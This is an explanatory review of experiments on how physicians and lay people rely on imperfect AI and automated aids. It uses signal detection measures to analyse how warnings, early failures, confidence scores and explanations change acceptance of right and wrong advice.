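In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically serious errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The trial tested these together. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians with this extra information scored 7.6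 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so by the earlier argument only the traffic light, which varied, could help physicians tell good recommendations from bad ones. The same physicians received both, so their effects can't be separated. The overall score also combines the cases with correct and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether c or d′ changed. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and at that rate scepticism alone can raise a score. If half of the suggestions that contradicted the radiologist in the earlier examples were wrong, moving her threshold from −0.77 to −0.30 would raise her right decisions from 65 to 69 in every 100 without changing d′.

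None of these trials reports H and F separately for clinicians with and without an accuracy figure, so it remains unknown whether a stated error rate changes c, d′ or both in clinicians.

Research with lay people goes back further, to experiments such as Lai and Tan's with hotel reviews in 2019. A lower threshold for accepting the AI's advice could explain their result. Kim and Song later described an AI to participants as 80% accurate, as having a 20% error rate, or not at all. Participants given either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than those given no description, and the wording made no difference. Because Kim and Song did not count accepted right and wrong recommendations separately, their result shows only that participants became less willing to follow the AI, not whether they got better at spotting its mistakes.

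Telling people how accurate a tool is can also make their judgement worse. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* describes an experiment in which about 600 people looked for cancers with the help of marking software that was 33%, 67% or 83% accurate. Those who knew the software's accuracy were worse than the others at distinguishing cancer from its absence (they had a lower d′) and were more willing to report a cancer.

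This d′ measures how well people told images with a cancer from images without one, not how well they told right marks from wrong ones. Even so, accurate information about the software should not make people worse at finding cancers. The figure may have drawn their attention towards the marks and away from the rest of the image. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in d′, and the most accurate software improved detection whether or not people knew its accuracy.

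### "20% of the recommendations are wrong"

The result that most clearly contradicts the argument against general error rates comes from a Spanish study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In it, 175 university students judged whether invented tissue samples showed a made-up disease, which depended on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. After passing a practice round without AI, they classified 60 samples, each shown below a recommendation from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on the other ten, which all had 40% dark and 60% light cells.

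Vicente and Matute had one group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct, while a third read nothing about its accuracy. They rounded the true error rate of 16.7% up to 20%. They cite earlier work, including an experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), as evidence that people tend to regard a model above 80% accuracy as reliable.

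The AI was right on all the samples with 60% dark cells, which were the mirror image of the ten misleading ones. H in the table comes from these samples and F from the misleading ones. The students saw the AI's answer from the start, so both rates count every answer that matched it.

| What students read about the AI | H | F | d′ | c | AI error rate they estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
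| 20% wrong | 0.93 | 0.13 | 2.60 | −0.18 | 27% |
| 80% correct | 0.94 | 0.20 | 2.40 | −0.36 | 35% |
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.29 | 2.20 | −0.55 | 22% |

Students who had read the 20% figure accepted fewer than half as many wrong recommendations as those who had read nothing, and they did about equally well when the AI was right. They also became less willing to follow the AI, and their d′ rose by 0.4.

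The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between the first and last rows was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, by which time the students without a figure had begun to follow the AI more. The group that read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either of the others. The students' error rates also varied greatly, which suggests that a minority followed the AI on nearly every misleading sample while most hardly ever did. The figure may therefore have led a few of that minority to check the AI's answers, rather than improving every student's judgement.

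Everyone had shown in practice that they could classify such samples alone, so a student who checked would almost certainly spot the error. The warning could therefore raise d′ just by making some students check more carefully.

The students who had read nothing estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but accepted the most wrong recommendations, so knowing the error rate does not explain why the others accepted fewer. The students who had read "80% correct" thought the AI had been wrong 35% of the time.

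H was 2 points lower among the warned students than among those who had read nothing, which the researchers reasonably treat as no difference. But F fell by 16 points, so if the loss in H were real, the warning would cause more errors than it prevented once correct recommendations outnumbered wrong ones by more than 8 to 1. Many clinical systems are right more often than that. With groups of about 60 students, the true loss could be anything from nothing to about 6 points, and a 6-point loss would lower that threshold to less than 3 to 1. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that a warning reduces over-reliance but too small to detect an increase in under-reliance that would outweigh that benefit in a clinic.

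In a second experiment, Vicente and Matute replaced the percentage with a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased. After the AI was switched off, students in all three experiments tended to repeat its mistake, but the 198 participants in this one did so less if they had read the warning. The third experiment added people who worked without AI from the beginning. The warning again gave some protection, but people who had help from the AI made more errors than those who had none, so for this task leaving out the AI would have worked better than warning people about it.

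### Searching beyond the marked area

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found a similar pattern among British volunteers with no medical background. They trained the volunteers to find masses in mammograms and to tell cancerous ones from benign ones. On some images, a red box marked a spot. In the first experiment, which used 400 images, 120 boxes marked a real mass and 90 marked something else, so 43% of the boxes were wrong.

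Half of the 40 volunteers in that experiment read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes could cause them to miss one. The messages had no effect on over-reliance. In the second experiment, Kunar and Watson strengthened both messages and told people either to use the boxes or to ignore them. Volunteers who read the stronger warning missed fewer masses and raised fewer false alarms when a box was wrong, and they still benefited when it was right, which means their d′ was higher.

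The researchers compared the warned volunteers with people they had urged to use the boxes, so part of the difference may be harm done by that recommendation. The stronger message also combined a warning with an order, and the order may have caused the effect.

The results also depended heavily on the images. Kunar and Watson had pasted the same eight masses into normal mammograms, and the volunteers had studied those masses in training. Anyone who looked straight at a mass could easily recognise it. A volunteer who distrusted the box and kept searching would therefore find the mass, and one who ignored a correct box could find it unaided.

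Real mammograms are less obliging. Even when working alone, radiologists in the Nottingham study overlooked some of the cancers that the software missed.

The effect of the strong warning also depended on prevalence. Half of the images in the first two experiments contained a mass. In the third, only one in ten did, and the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed masses, which matter most to patients. The third experiment was closer to clinical conditions but still far from them. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

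### Users of language models

People who ask a language model for advice often can't check the answer by rereading it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 2025 experiment in which Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people such advice, some of it wrong, on LSAT logic questions and on estimating numbers from pictures. The researchers compared three ways to discourage blind reliance: a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of the words the model was least sure of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it.

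All three reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which is following good advice and rejecting bad advice. A higher threshold with an unchanged d′ would produce this result. In some conditions, participants also became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have, or not relying on it when they should have.

Of the three, only the disclaimer was the same for every answer. Highlighting varied from answer to answer, so it could in principle have raised d′. It generally didn't, perhaps because the model's uncertainty about a word is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is wrong, or because people didn't know how to use the information.

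The same review covers an experiment in which Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had written.

The results probably differ from those of Vicente and Matute's students because the advice was harder to check. A student who doubted the AI could see at once which colour of cell was more common. Someone who doubts a model's answer to a logic question has to solve the question, and if she could do that reliably she would hardly need the advice. In diagnosis, a radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but a physician who doubts a suggested diagnosis may have to order a test and wait for the result.

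## The first failure: before and after an AI's first mistake

Warnings and stated error rates describe mistakes that people have not yet seen. Anyone who uses an AI for long enough will also come across one, and researchers use the term "first-failure effect" for two separate findings about how people behave before and after that. People often miss an automated system's first error when it follows a run of correct outputs. Once they notice an error, they trust the system less and may start to reject its correct outputs too. A radiologist could show both effects with the same software if she accepted its first wrong mark in March, learned in April that the biopsy found no cancer, and dismissed several correct marks in May.

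Both findings come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which has long focused on pilots and control-room operators. Lee and Moray demonstrated the loss of trust in a 1992 experiment, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, choosing whether its pumps and heater worked automatically or by hand, and rated their trust after every trial. Trust grew slightly while the plant ran well and fell steeply when a pump failed.

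Researchers study missed errors as a form of complacency, the poor monitoring of automation that people assume is working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

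*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of first failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process, some of them with an aid that was right for several trials and then, without notice, gave either wrong advice or none. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice did.

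When her software crashes, a radiologist knows that she is on her own, but when it overlooks a cancer, it leaves the image unmarked, just as it would for a healthy woman.

### The first wrong diagnosis

The most detailed experiments on a missed first error come from Berlin, where Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 2012). When a valve jammed or a sensor broke, an alarm went off and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. Students could accept it at once or first open gauges for tank levels and gas flows, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. A full check showed whether the diagnosis was right.

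In the first of two experiments, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones. Of about 40 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Among students working without an aid, 93% identified the same fault correctly.

In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) says that the more work automation does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails. The Berlin results only partly fit this idea. One version of the aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the most automated version carried them out once the student agreed. Students accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three, but only those with the most automated aid failed to improve at controlling the system by hand.

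The second experiment varied what students had seen of the aid before it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. According to an earlier account of the experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), the 88 students each practised diagnosing faults without the aid for about four hours and had to pass a test. The researchers told them all that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check every diagnosis before confirming it.

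| What the aid had done before the final wrong diagnosis | Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 |
| 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 |
| 1 wrong diagnosis, then 5 correct | 0 of 22 |
| 1 wrong diagnosis, then 20 correct | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (5%). The researchers had warned everyone, so the difference shows what seeing a failure adds to a warning.

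The length of the run made no significant difference. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row accepted the wrong one less often than those who had seen five, but the groups were too small for that to mean much. The results don't support the idea that people grow steadily more careless with every correct output, and whether students had ever seen the aid fail mattered more than the length of the run.

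Manzey and colleagues do not report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so we cannot calculate d′. It probably rose, because while the aid was right, students who had seen it fail opened 97% of the gauges they needed, against 92% for the others. The gauges could show whether a diagnosis was correct, whereas a second look at a mammogram is rarely as conclusive.

### Three routes to following wrong advice

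People can follow wrong advice because they don't check it fully, because they see contrary evidence and discount it, or because they look at the evidence without taking it in. The Berlin group came across the third of these in their first experiment. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every gauge they needed to check it, and only seven had left any out. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each gauge, while those who missed it had spent no more time than when the aid was right.

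In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had decided, and asked what the gauges had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary gauges. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report the readings. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was well below normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

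Some of the four may have read the gauges properly and forgotten them within moments. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because 73 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis remembered everything they had checked. But 11 people are too few to show how often each explanation applies.

A warning is most likely to help people who don't check fully, since they can respond by checking more. It might also help those who discount contrary evidence, by giving them a reason to put less weight on the AI. People who look at the evidence without taking in what it shows are harder to help. A warning may lead a radiologist to open last year's mammogram, but she can still glance at it expecting to find what the software suggested. A hospital that logs which images its readers open would record this as a proper check.

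All 11 students had heard the warning, so it did not close any of the three routes. More students might have made the same mistake without it, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

### Learning about one kind of failure

Experiencing a failure may protect people only against the same kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same spacecraft simulation with 23 engineering students. They told all the students that the aid could fail and to check the system themselves. During training, about half also encountered two faults that the aid did not report.

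In the main session, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. One real failure had brought the first group's rate close to the trained group's, which the warning had not done, although each percentage comes from only about ten people.

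At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. Students whose aid had missed faults in training did no better than the others. They had learned to watch the system while the aid was silent, but not to question what it displayed. An earlier experiment by members of the same research group found the opposite: students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

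Lee and See call this high functional specificity. Bahner and colleagues regard it as desirable, because a fault in one function need not mean a fault in another. But it also means that a radiologist who catches the software marking a harmless skin fold may check its marks more critically and still trust it on the images it leaves unmarked. In the Nottingham study, readers missed many more cancers on unmarked images than they had without the software.

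### Both effects in signal detection terms

A run of correct outputs gives a clinician good reason to accept the AI's advice more readily, so her threshold falls. If she also checks less, she has poorer evidence about each suggestion, and her d′ falls too. Incomplete checking and looking without seeing both reduce d′ this way. Discounting is closer to a very low threshold, because the person has the evidence but accepts the advice anyway. After she notices an error, her threshold rises for every suggestion, including the correct ones.

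The case of the radiologist from the earlier examples, whose AI is right in 90% of cases, shows how much the consequences can differ. The shifts in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Radiologist's state | d′ | c | H | F | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.03 | −0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 86 |
| More accepting after a run of correct outputs | 1.03 | −1.20 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 88 |
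| More accepting, and checking less | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Sceptical after noticing an error | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 111 |

Becoming more accepting does little harm by itself, because this AI is usually right when it contradicts her. Checking less does more harm. She makes the most errors after she has noticed a mistake and become sceptical, even though she then accepts the fewest wrong suggestions.

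How much one error should change her reliance on the AI depends on what she already knew about it. Suppose she starts out knowing nothing about the AI and sees 20 correct outputs in a row. A standard estimate of its accuracy adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives 21 out of 22, or 95%. One error then lowers the estimate to 21 out of 23, or 91%. Her best criterion moves from about −1.6 to −0.9, so she should be noticeably more careful but still accept most suggestions that contradict her.

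If she had known from a trial with thousands of patients that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she would have expected errors, and a single one should hardly change her threshold. Without such a figure, people may start with unrealistic expectations of the AI. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people expect automation to be flawless, and that this may be why they often underestimate the reliability of aids that sometimes err.

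### How trust recovers

In the second Berlin experiment, students whose aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start rated their trust in it much lower afterwards. Their trust was still low after five correct diagnoses and took about 20 to recover. Even then, they went on opening nearly all the necessary gauges to check the aid, so the early failure affected their checking for longer than their reported trust.

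Trust ratings therefore cannot substitute for measures of behaviour. The correlation between how much people say they trust automation and how much they depend on it is often low, according to slides from a 2021 National Academies event.

Yang and colleagues had 75 adults rate their trust in an automated aid after each of 40 trials. In each trial, participants said which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. They learned whether their final answer was right before rating their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

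Trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average after a correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong one, so one error cancelled out the gain from roughly three correct recommendations, compared with 20 in Berlin. The Berlin students had seen a single error from an aid that was otherwise always right, while Yang's participants saw errors regularly. The two groups also used different scales.

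The drop in trust also depended on how the trial ended. When participants had been right at first and a wrong recommendation led them to a wrong final answer, their trust fell by 5.0 points. It fell by 3.7 points when they kept their right answer, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake. A radiologist who catches a false mark herself may likewise lose less trust in the software than one who recalls a healthy woman because of it.

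Trust does not always recover when a system improves. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada had people use an automated aid for 300 trials while its reliability rose from 50% to 100%. Nobody told the users directly how well it was performing, and their trust kept falling throughout, even after the aid had stopped making mistakes. The researchers suspect that users decided early on that the aid was not worth consulting, so they never noticed the improvement. Hospitals could face a similar problem when a supplier replaces a poor version of its software with a better one.

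Telling people in advance about possible malfunctions may reduce the drop in trust when one happens. In two driving-simulator experiments, a self-driving car malfunctioned partway through the journey. Drivers' trust fell, then recovered as the car went on working. In the second experiment, some drivers had learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction, such as reflections from the side of a truck, and had practised one. Their trust did not fall significantly, while average trust among uninformed drivers fell from 5.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale and was back at about 5.6 by the next measurement. Knowing about malfunctions did not noticeably lower drivers' trust at the outset.

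The informed drivers had both read an explanation and experienced a malfunction, so either could have made the difference. The groups also had only 11 to 13 people each. The car signalled its malfunction and pulled over safely, whereas a diagnostic AI displays wrong answers the same way as right ones. The experiments therefore show how information may steady trust after an obvious failure, but not whether it helps people notice a hidden one.

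### Errors that nobody notices

An error can change someone's trust only if she learns about it. In the spacecraft simulation, the alarm stayed red when a student ordered the wrong repair, but a radiologist has no such alarm. If she recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark, she may see the biopsy result within weeks. If she accepts a false all-clear, she may not hear of the cancer for years, and if she dismisses a correct mark, she may not find out that the AI was right. The mistakes she learns about will therefore be mostly false marks. That could make her too sceptical of marks without changing her trust in unmarked images.

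Even immediate feedback may not be enough for physicians to recognize an AI's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), most physicians did not learn from repeated patient results that contradicted an AI's classification. The researchers recruited the physicians online and had each one decide, for each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, whether to give a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

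The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
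| Gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' decisions helped hide the error. With the effective drug, an average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. She would therefore have seen about 65% of the first group recover and 48% of the second, which seems to confirm the AI's classification. To see that it was wrong, she had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but she had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

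That excuse is weaker for the useless drug. An average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, the same share as among those she treated. She still rated the drug's effectiveness in that group close to 50.

The mistake was visible only in the pattern of results, not in any single patient, since some "highly sensitive" patients would fail to recover even if the classification were right. Some errors in diagnostic AI are like this, such as a risk score that is slightly too high for one group of patients. Clinicians who meet these errors may never have a first failure to react to.

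After seeing all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who thought it less reliable did not follow it significantly less. In an earlier experiment by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public also failed to learn from results.

The researchers did not tell the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests, and they think the physicians probably assumed it had. They also note that physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to. The experiments did not include a warning or a correct classification for comparison, so they cannot show whether a warning would have helped or what the physicians' d′ was. The physicians also had much less information than they would have about a real patient.

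Most other evidence on first failures comes from people without medical training. The Berlin experiments used engineering students, and Yang and colleagues tested adults on a picture-memory task. Studies of clinicians have seldom followed them long enough to observe either effect. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most assessed short-term task performance. Only 57 measured trust, 41 of them by asking people about it.

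In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the AI's first ten suggestions were correct for every reader, so the results can't show whether this start made readers more likely to accept the wrong suggestions that followed. To find out, researchers would have to vary when the AI makes its first error, and record H and F before and after it.

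## What improves the ability to tell right from wrong advice

Checking helped the Berlin students because their gauges showed different readings when the aid was wrong. A clinician checking an AI's suggestion can use her own assessment of the case and what the software shows her, such as a confidence score or an explanation. A hospital can also arrange the work so that she has fewer suggestions to judge.

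### Endoscopists and a changing label

In a colonoscopy, the doctor tries to tell from the video whether a growth in the bowel is an adenoma, which can become cancerous, or a harmless type. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to classify growths in 504 video clips, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI software that displayed its diagnosis. Laboratory analysis of the tissue supplied the reference diagnosis. The endoscopists were right 76.8% of the time alone and 80.2% with the AI.

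The researchers measured the AI's influence as a change in the odds of a right answer. Correct advice multiplied those odds by 3.48, while wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54 (equivalent to dividing by 1.85). An endoscopist who would be right 75% of the time alone would be right 91% of the time with correct advice and 62% of the time with wrong advice.

The AI's answer shifted endoscopists' odds further when it was right than when it was wrong, which suggests they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. If they had given the answer the same weight every time, it would have shifted their odds by about the same factor in both cases.

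The endoscopists seem to have told right advice from wrong by watching how the AI behaved. The software gave no confidence score, but its label could change from one frame to the next, or be replaced by a notice that it had no prediction. The endoscopists treated a stable label as a sign of confidence. Reverberi and colleagues asked them to rate how confident the AI seemed on each growth.

| How confident the AI seemed | How often the AI was right | How often endoscopists who had disagreed switched to its answer |
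|---|---|---|
| Very low | 67% | 28% |
| Low | 72% | 44% |
| High | 86% | 83% |
| Very high | 91% | 89% |

The endoscopists' impressions of the AI's confidence were a useful but weak guide to whether it was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong AI answer, the right one seemed more confident about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is the area under the curve, or AUC, where 50% means that confidence is no guide and 100% means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. The endoscopists' confidence in their own unaided diagnoses had an AUC of about 60%, and it influenced them less than the AI's apparent confidence did. They switched in 60% of disagreements when they had been very sure of themselves, and in 70% when they had been very unsure.

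Wrong advice reduced the odds of a right answer more for experts than for less experienced endoscopists, dividing them by about 2.2 and 1.6 respectively, while correct advice helped both groups by similar factors. Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the experts were readier to accept a wrong label of "adenoma", and removing a harmless growth is usually a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous one. If so, the experts had a lower threshold for accepting one type of advice, but were not necessarily worse at judging whether it was right.

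The session with the AI always came second, so practice could have made correct advice look more helpful than it was and wrong advice less harmful. An improvement from about 77% to 82% through practice alone would account for the whole gap between 3.48 and 1.85. The endoscopists probably did not improve that much, because nobody told them which answers were right. They had also received general warnings about the AI's accuracy. Reverberi and colleagues think that the cues on the screen mattered more, but every endoscopist had both, so the study cannot separate their effects.

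The researchers also report that doctor and AI together did better than either alone. Whether they did better than the AI alone depends on how one counts the growths on which its label was uncertain. With the AI's help, the endoscopists achieved 80.2% accuracy. The AI alone was right on 79.3% of all growths if uncertain labels count as errors, but on 84.5% if those growths are left out.

### Confidence that tracks errors

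A developer could display the AI's confidence directly, so that users don't have to guess it from a label that keeps changing. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculated how useful such a score could be. They assume that the AI's scores for its right and wrong answers, on a suitable scale, follow two normal distributions with equal variance. Signal detection theory uses the same model for a clinician's impressions. If the centres of the two distributions are m standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(m/√2).

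A person who is right in a share p_C of cases should take the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies a chance of being right above p_C, and otherwise keep her own. For an AI that is right in a share p_A of cases, the position of that switching point, measured from the centre of the right-answer curve, is:

r = [logit(p_C) − logit(p_A)] / m − m/2

where logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. The share of right final answers is then:

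p_A × [1 − Φ(r)] + p_C × [p_A × Φ(r) + (1 − p_A) × Φ(r + m)]

The first term covers cases where the AI is confident and right. The second covers cases where its confidence falls short and the person's own answer is right. For the radiologist from the earlier examples, who is right in 80% of cases, the formula gives these results:

| AUC of the AI's confidence | Right answers with an AI that is 80% accurate | Right answers with an AI that is 90% accurate |
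|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 63% | 83% | 90% |
| 75% | 86% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 92% | 95% |

An 80% accurate system can therefore serve her better than a 90% accurate system with uninformative confidence, but only if the AUC of the weaker system's confidence is above about 90%. At an AUC of 63%, the figure for the endoscopists' impressions, confidence adds three points to the weaker system and almost nothing to the stronger one, because she should nearly always follow the stronger one. If she were only guessing, confidence would make no difference, and she should let the more accurate AI decide.

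Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 American adults, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. Participants then saw the AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and learned whether they had been right. Each worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials. Their initial answers were correct about 55% of the time. The third column gives the formula's result for someone who has a 55% chance of being right on every trial.

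| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Formula | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 77% | 78% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four that were right 66% of the time. Participants came close to the maximum given by the formula without being taught how to combine their judgement with the AI's. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score varies from case to case, so it can raise d′.

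However, the experiment made this unusually easy. Participants learned the right answer after every trial and could work out what the scores meant, whereas radiologists rarely get such prompt feedback. An AUC of 99% is also close to perfect. The formula relies on the optimistic assumption that the person's accuracy is unrelated to the AI's confidence. On real images, the AI's confidence will often be low on cases that the radiologist already finds difficult, so it adds less to what she already knows.

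Language models' ratings of their own confidence can be a poor guide to which of their answers are wrong. When researchers tested several older models on radiology explanations, GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on 94% of its safety-critical errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 62% of its own. A clinician would learn little from such ratings unless the models rated their correct answers even higher.

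AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 experiment on model confidence by Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. Ten radiology readers diagnosed 100 chest-imaging cases with suggestions from a language model. In one set-up, GPT-5 worked from a radiologist's written description of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. Readers were more likely to use the suggestions well when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (2.06). The model's confidence helped experts somewhat less.

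Expertise also roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. That could reflect better judgement or just more scepticism, which helps when a model is wrong almost three times out of four. AuntMinnie doesn't report how expertise affected the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

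The Seoul readers also saw the model's reasoning for each diagnosis, which the researchers scored for quality. Better reasoning reduced the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but had a larger effect on wrong suggestions, raising the odds of accepting them (1.71). If anything, readers became worse at telling the two apart, as measured by d′. In one case, the patient had a benign-looking tumour of the lining of the lung, and four of the five readers accepted the model's suggestion of a different tumour, synovial sarcoma, for which its reasoning had scored 4 out of 5.

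The most encouraging result for explanations comes from a study in Milan by Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with an AI's recommended BI-RADS category, and finally with the category and a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI most. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, altered recommendations shown before the radiologist had decided misled readers in 36.1% of readings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

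The least experienced readers improved the most, with their rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. On recommendations the researchers had not altered, readers' accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore did not make readers too sceptical to benefit from the AI, which suggests that d′ rose. A figure for the unaltered recommendations with the AI but no heatmaps would make this more certain, since readers might have accepted even more of them without heatmaps.

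Two larger experiments point the other way. The first, reported in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays each. A simulated AI offered a diagnosis with either a box around the suspicious area (a local explanation) or similar images from earlier patients (a global one). RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* gives the physicians' accuracy.

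| Explanation | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar earlier images | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when it drew a box, whether or not it was right. But the figures don't show that boxes made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. If we count every wrong answer given with wrong advice as an acceptance, d′ is about 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with earlier images, while c is −1.09 with boxes and −0.84 with earlier images, which means boxes shifted physicians towards accepting. A physician can confirm a real patch of pneumonia when a box marks it, which could explain why boxes helped so much when the AI was right. The calculation is rough, because the physicians gave no first opinions and some would have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone. The experiment also had no group without explanations.

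The second experiment in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did include such a group. For each of 15 written cases, 257 medical students in Wuhan spread 100 points over five possible drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then spread the points again. The researchers measured accuracy as the points a student put on the right drug, and paid students for it. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, and the students had scored 62% on a similar test without it.

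An explanation raised the students' accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. Because the students had given initial opinions, we can look only at cases where they and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| Cases | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Student first wrong, AI right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
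| Student first right, AI wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |

If these points are treated as acceptance rates, H rises from about 0.75 to 0.88 and F from about 0.64 to 0.79. c then moves from −0.51 to −1.00, while d′ hardly changes, from 0.30 to 0.40. The explanations mostly made students follow the AI more. Because the AI was right more often than they were, this raised their average accuracy by 3.3 points. But when the AI was wrong, the accuracy of students who had been right at first fell by 14 points.

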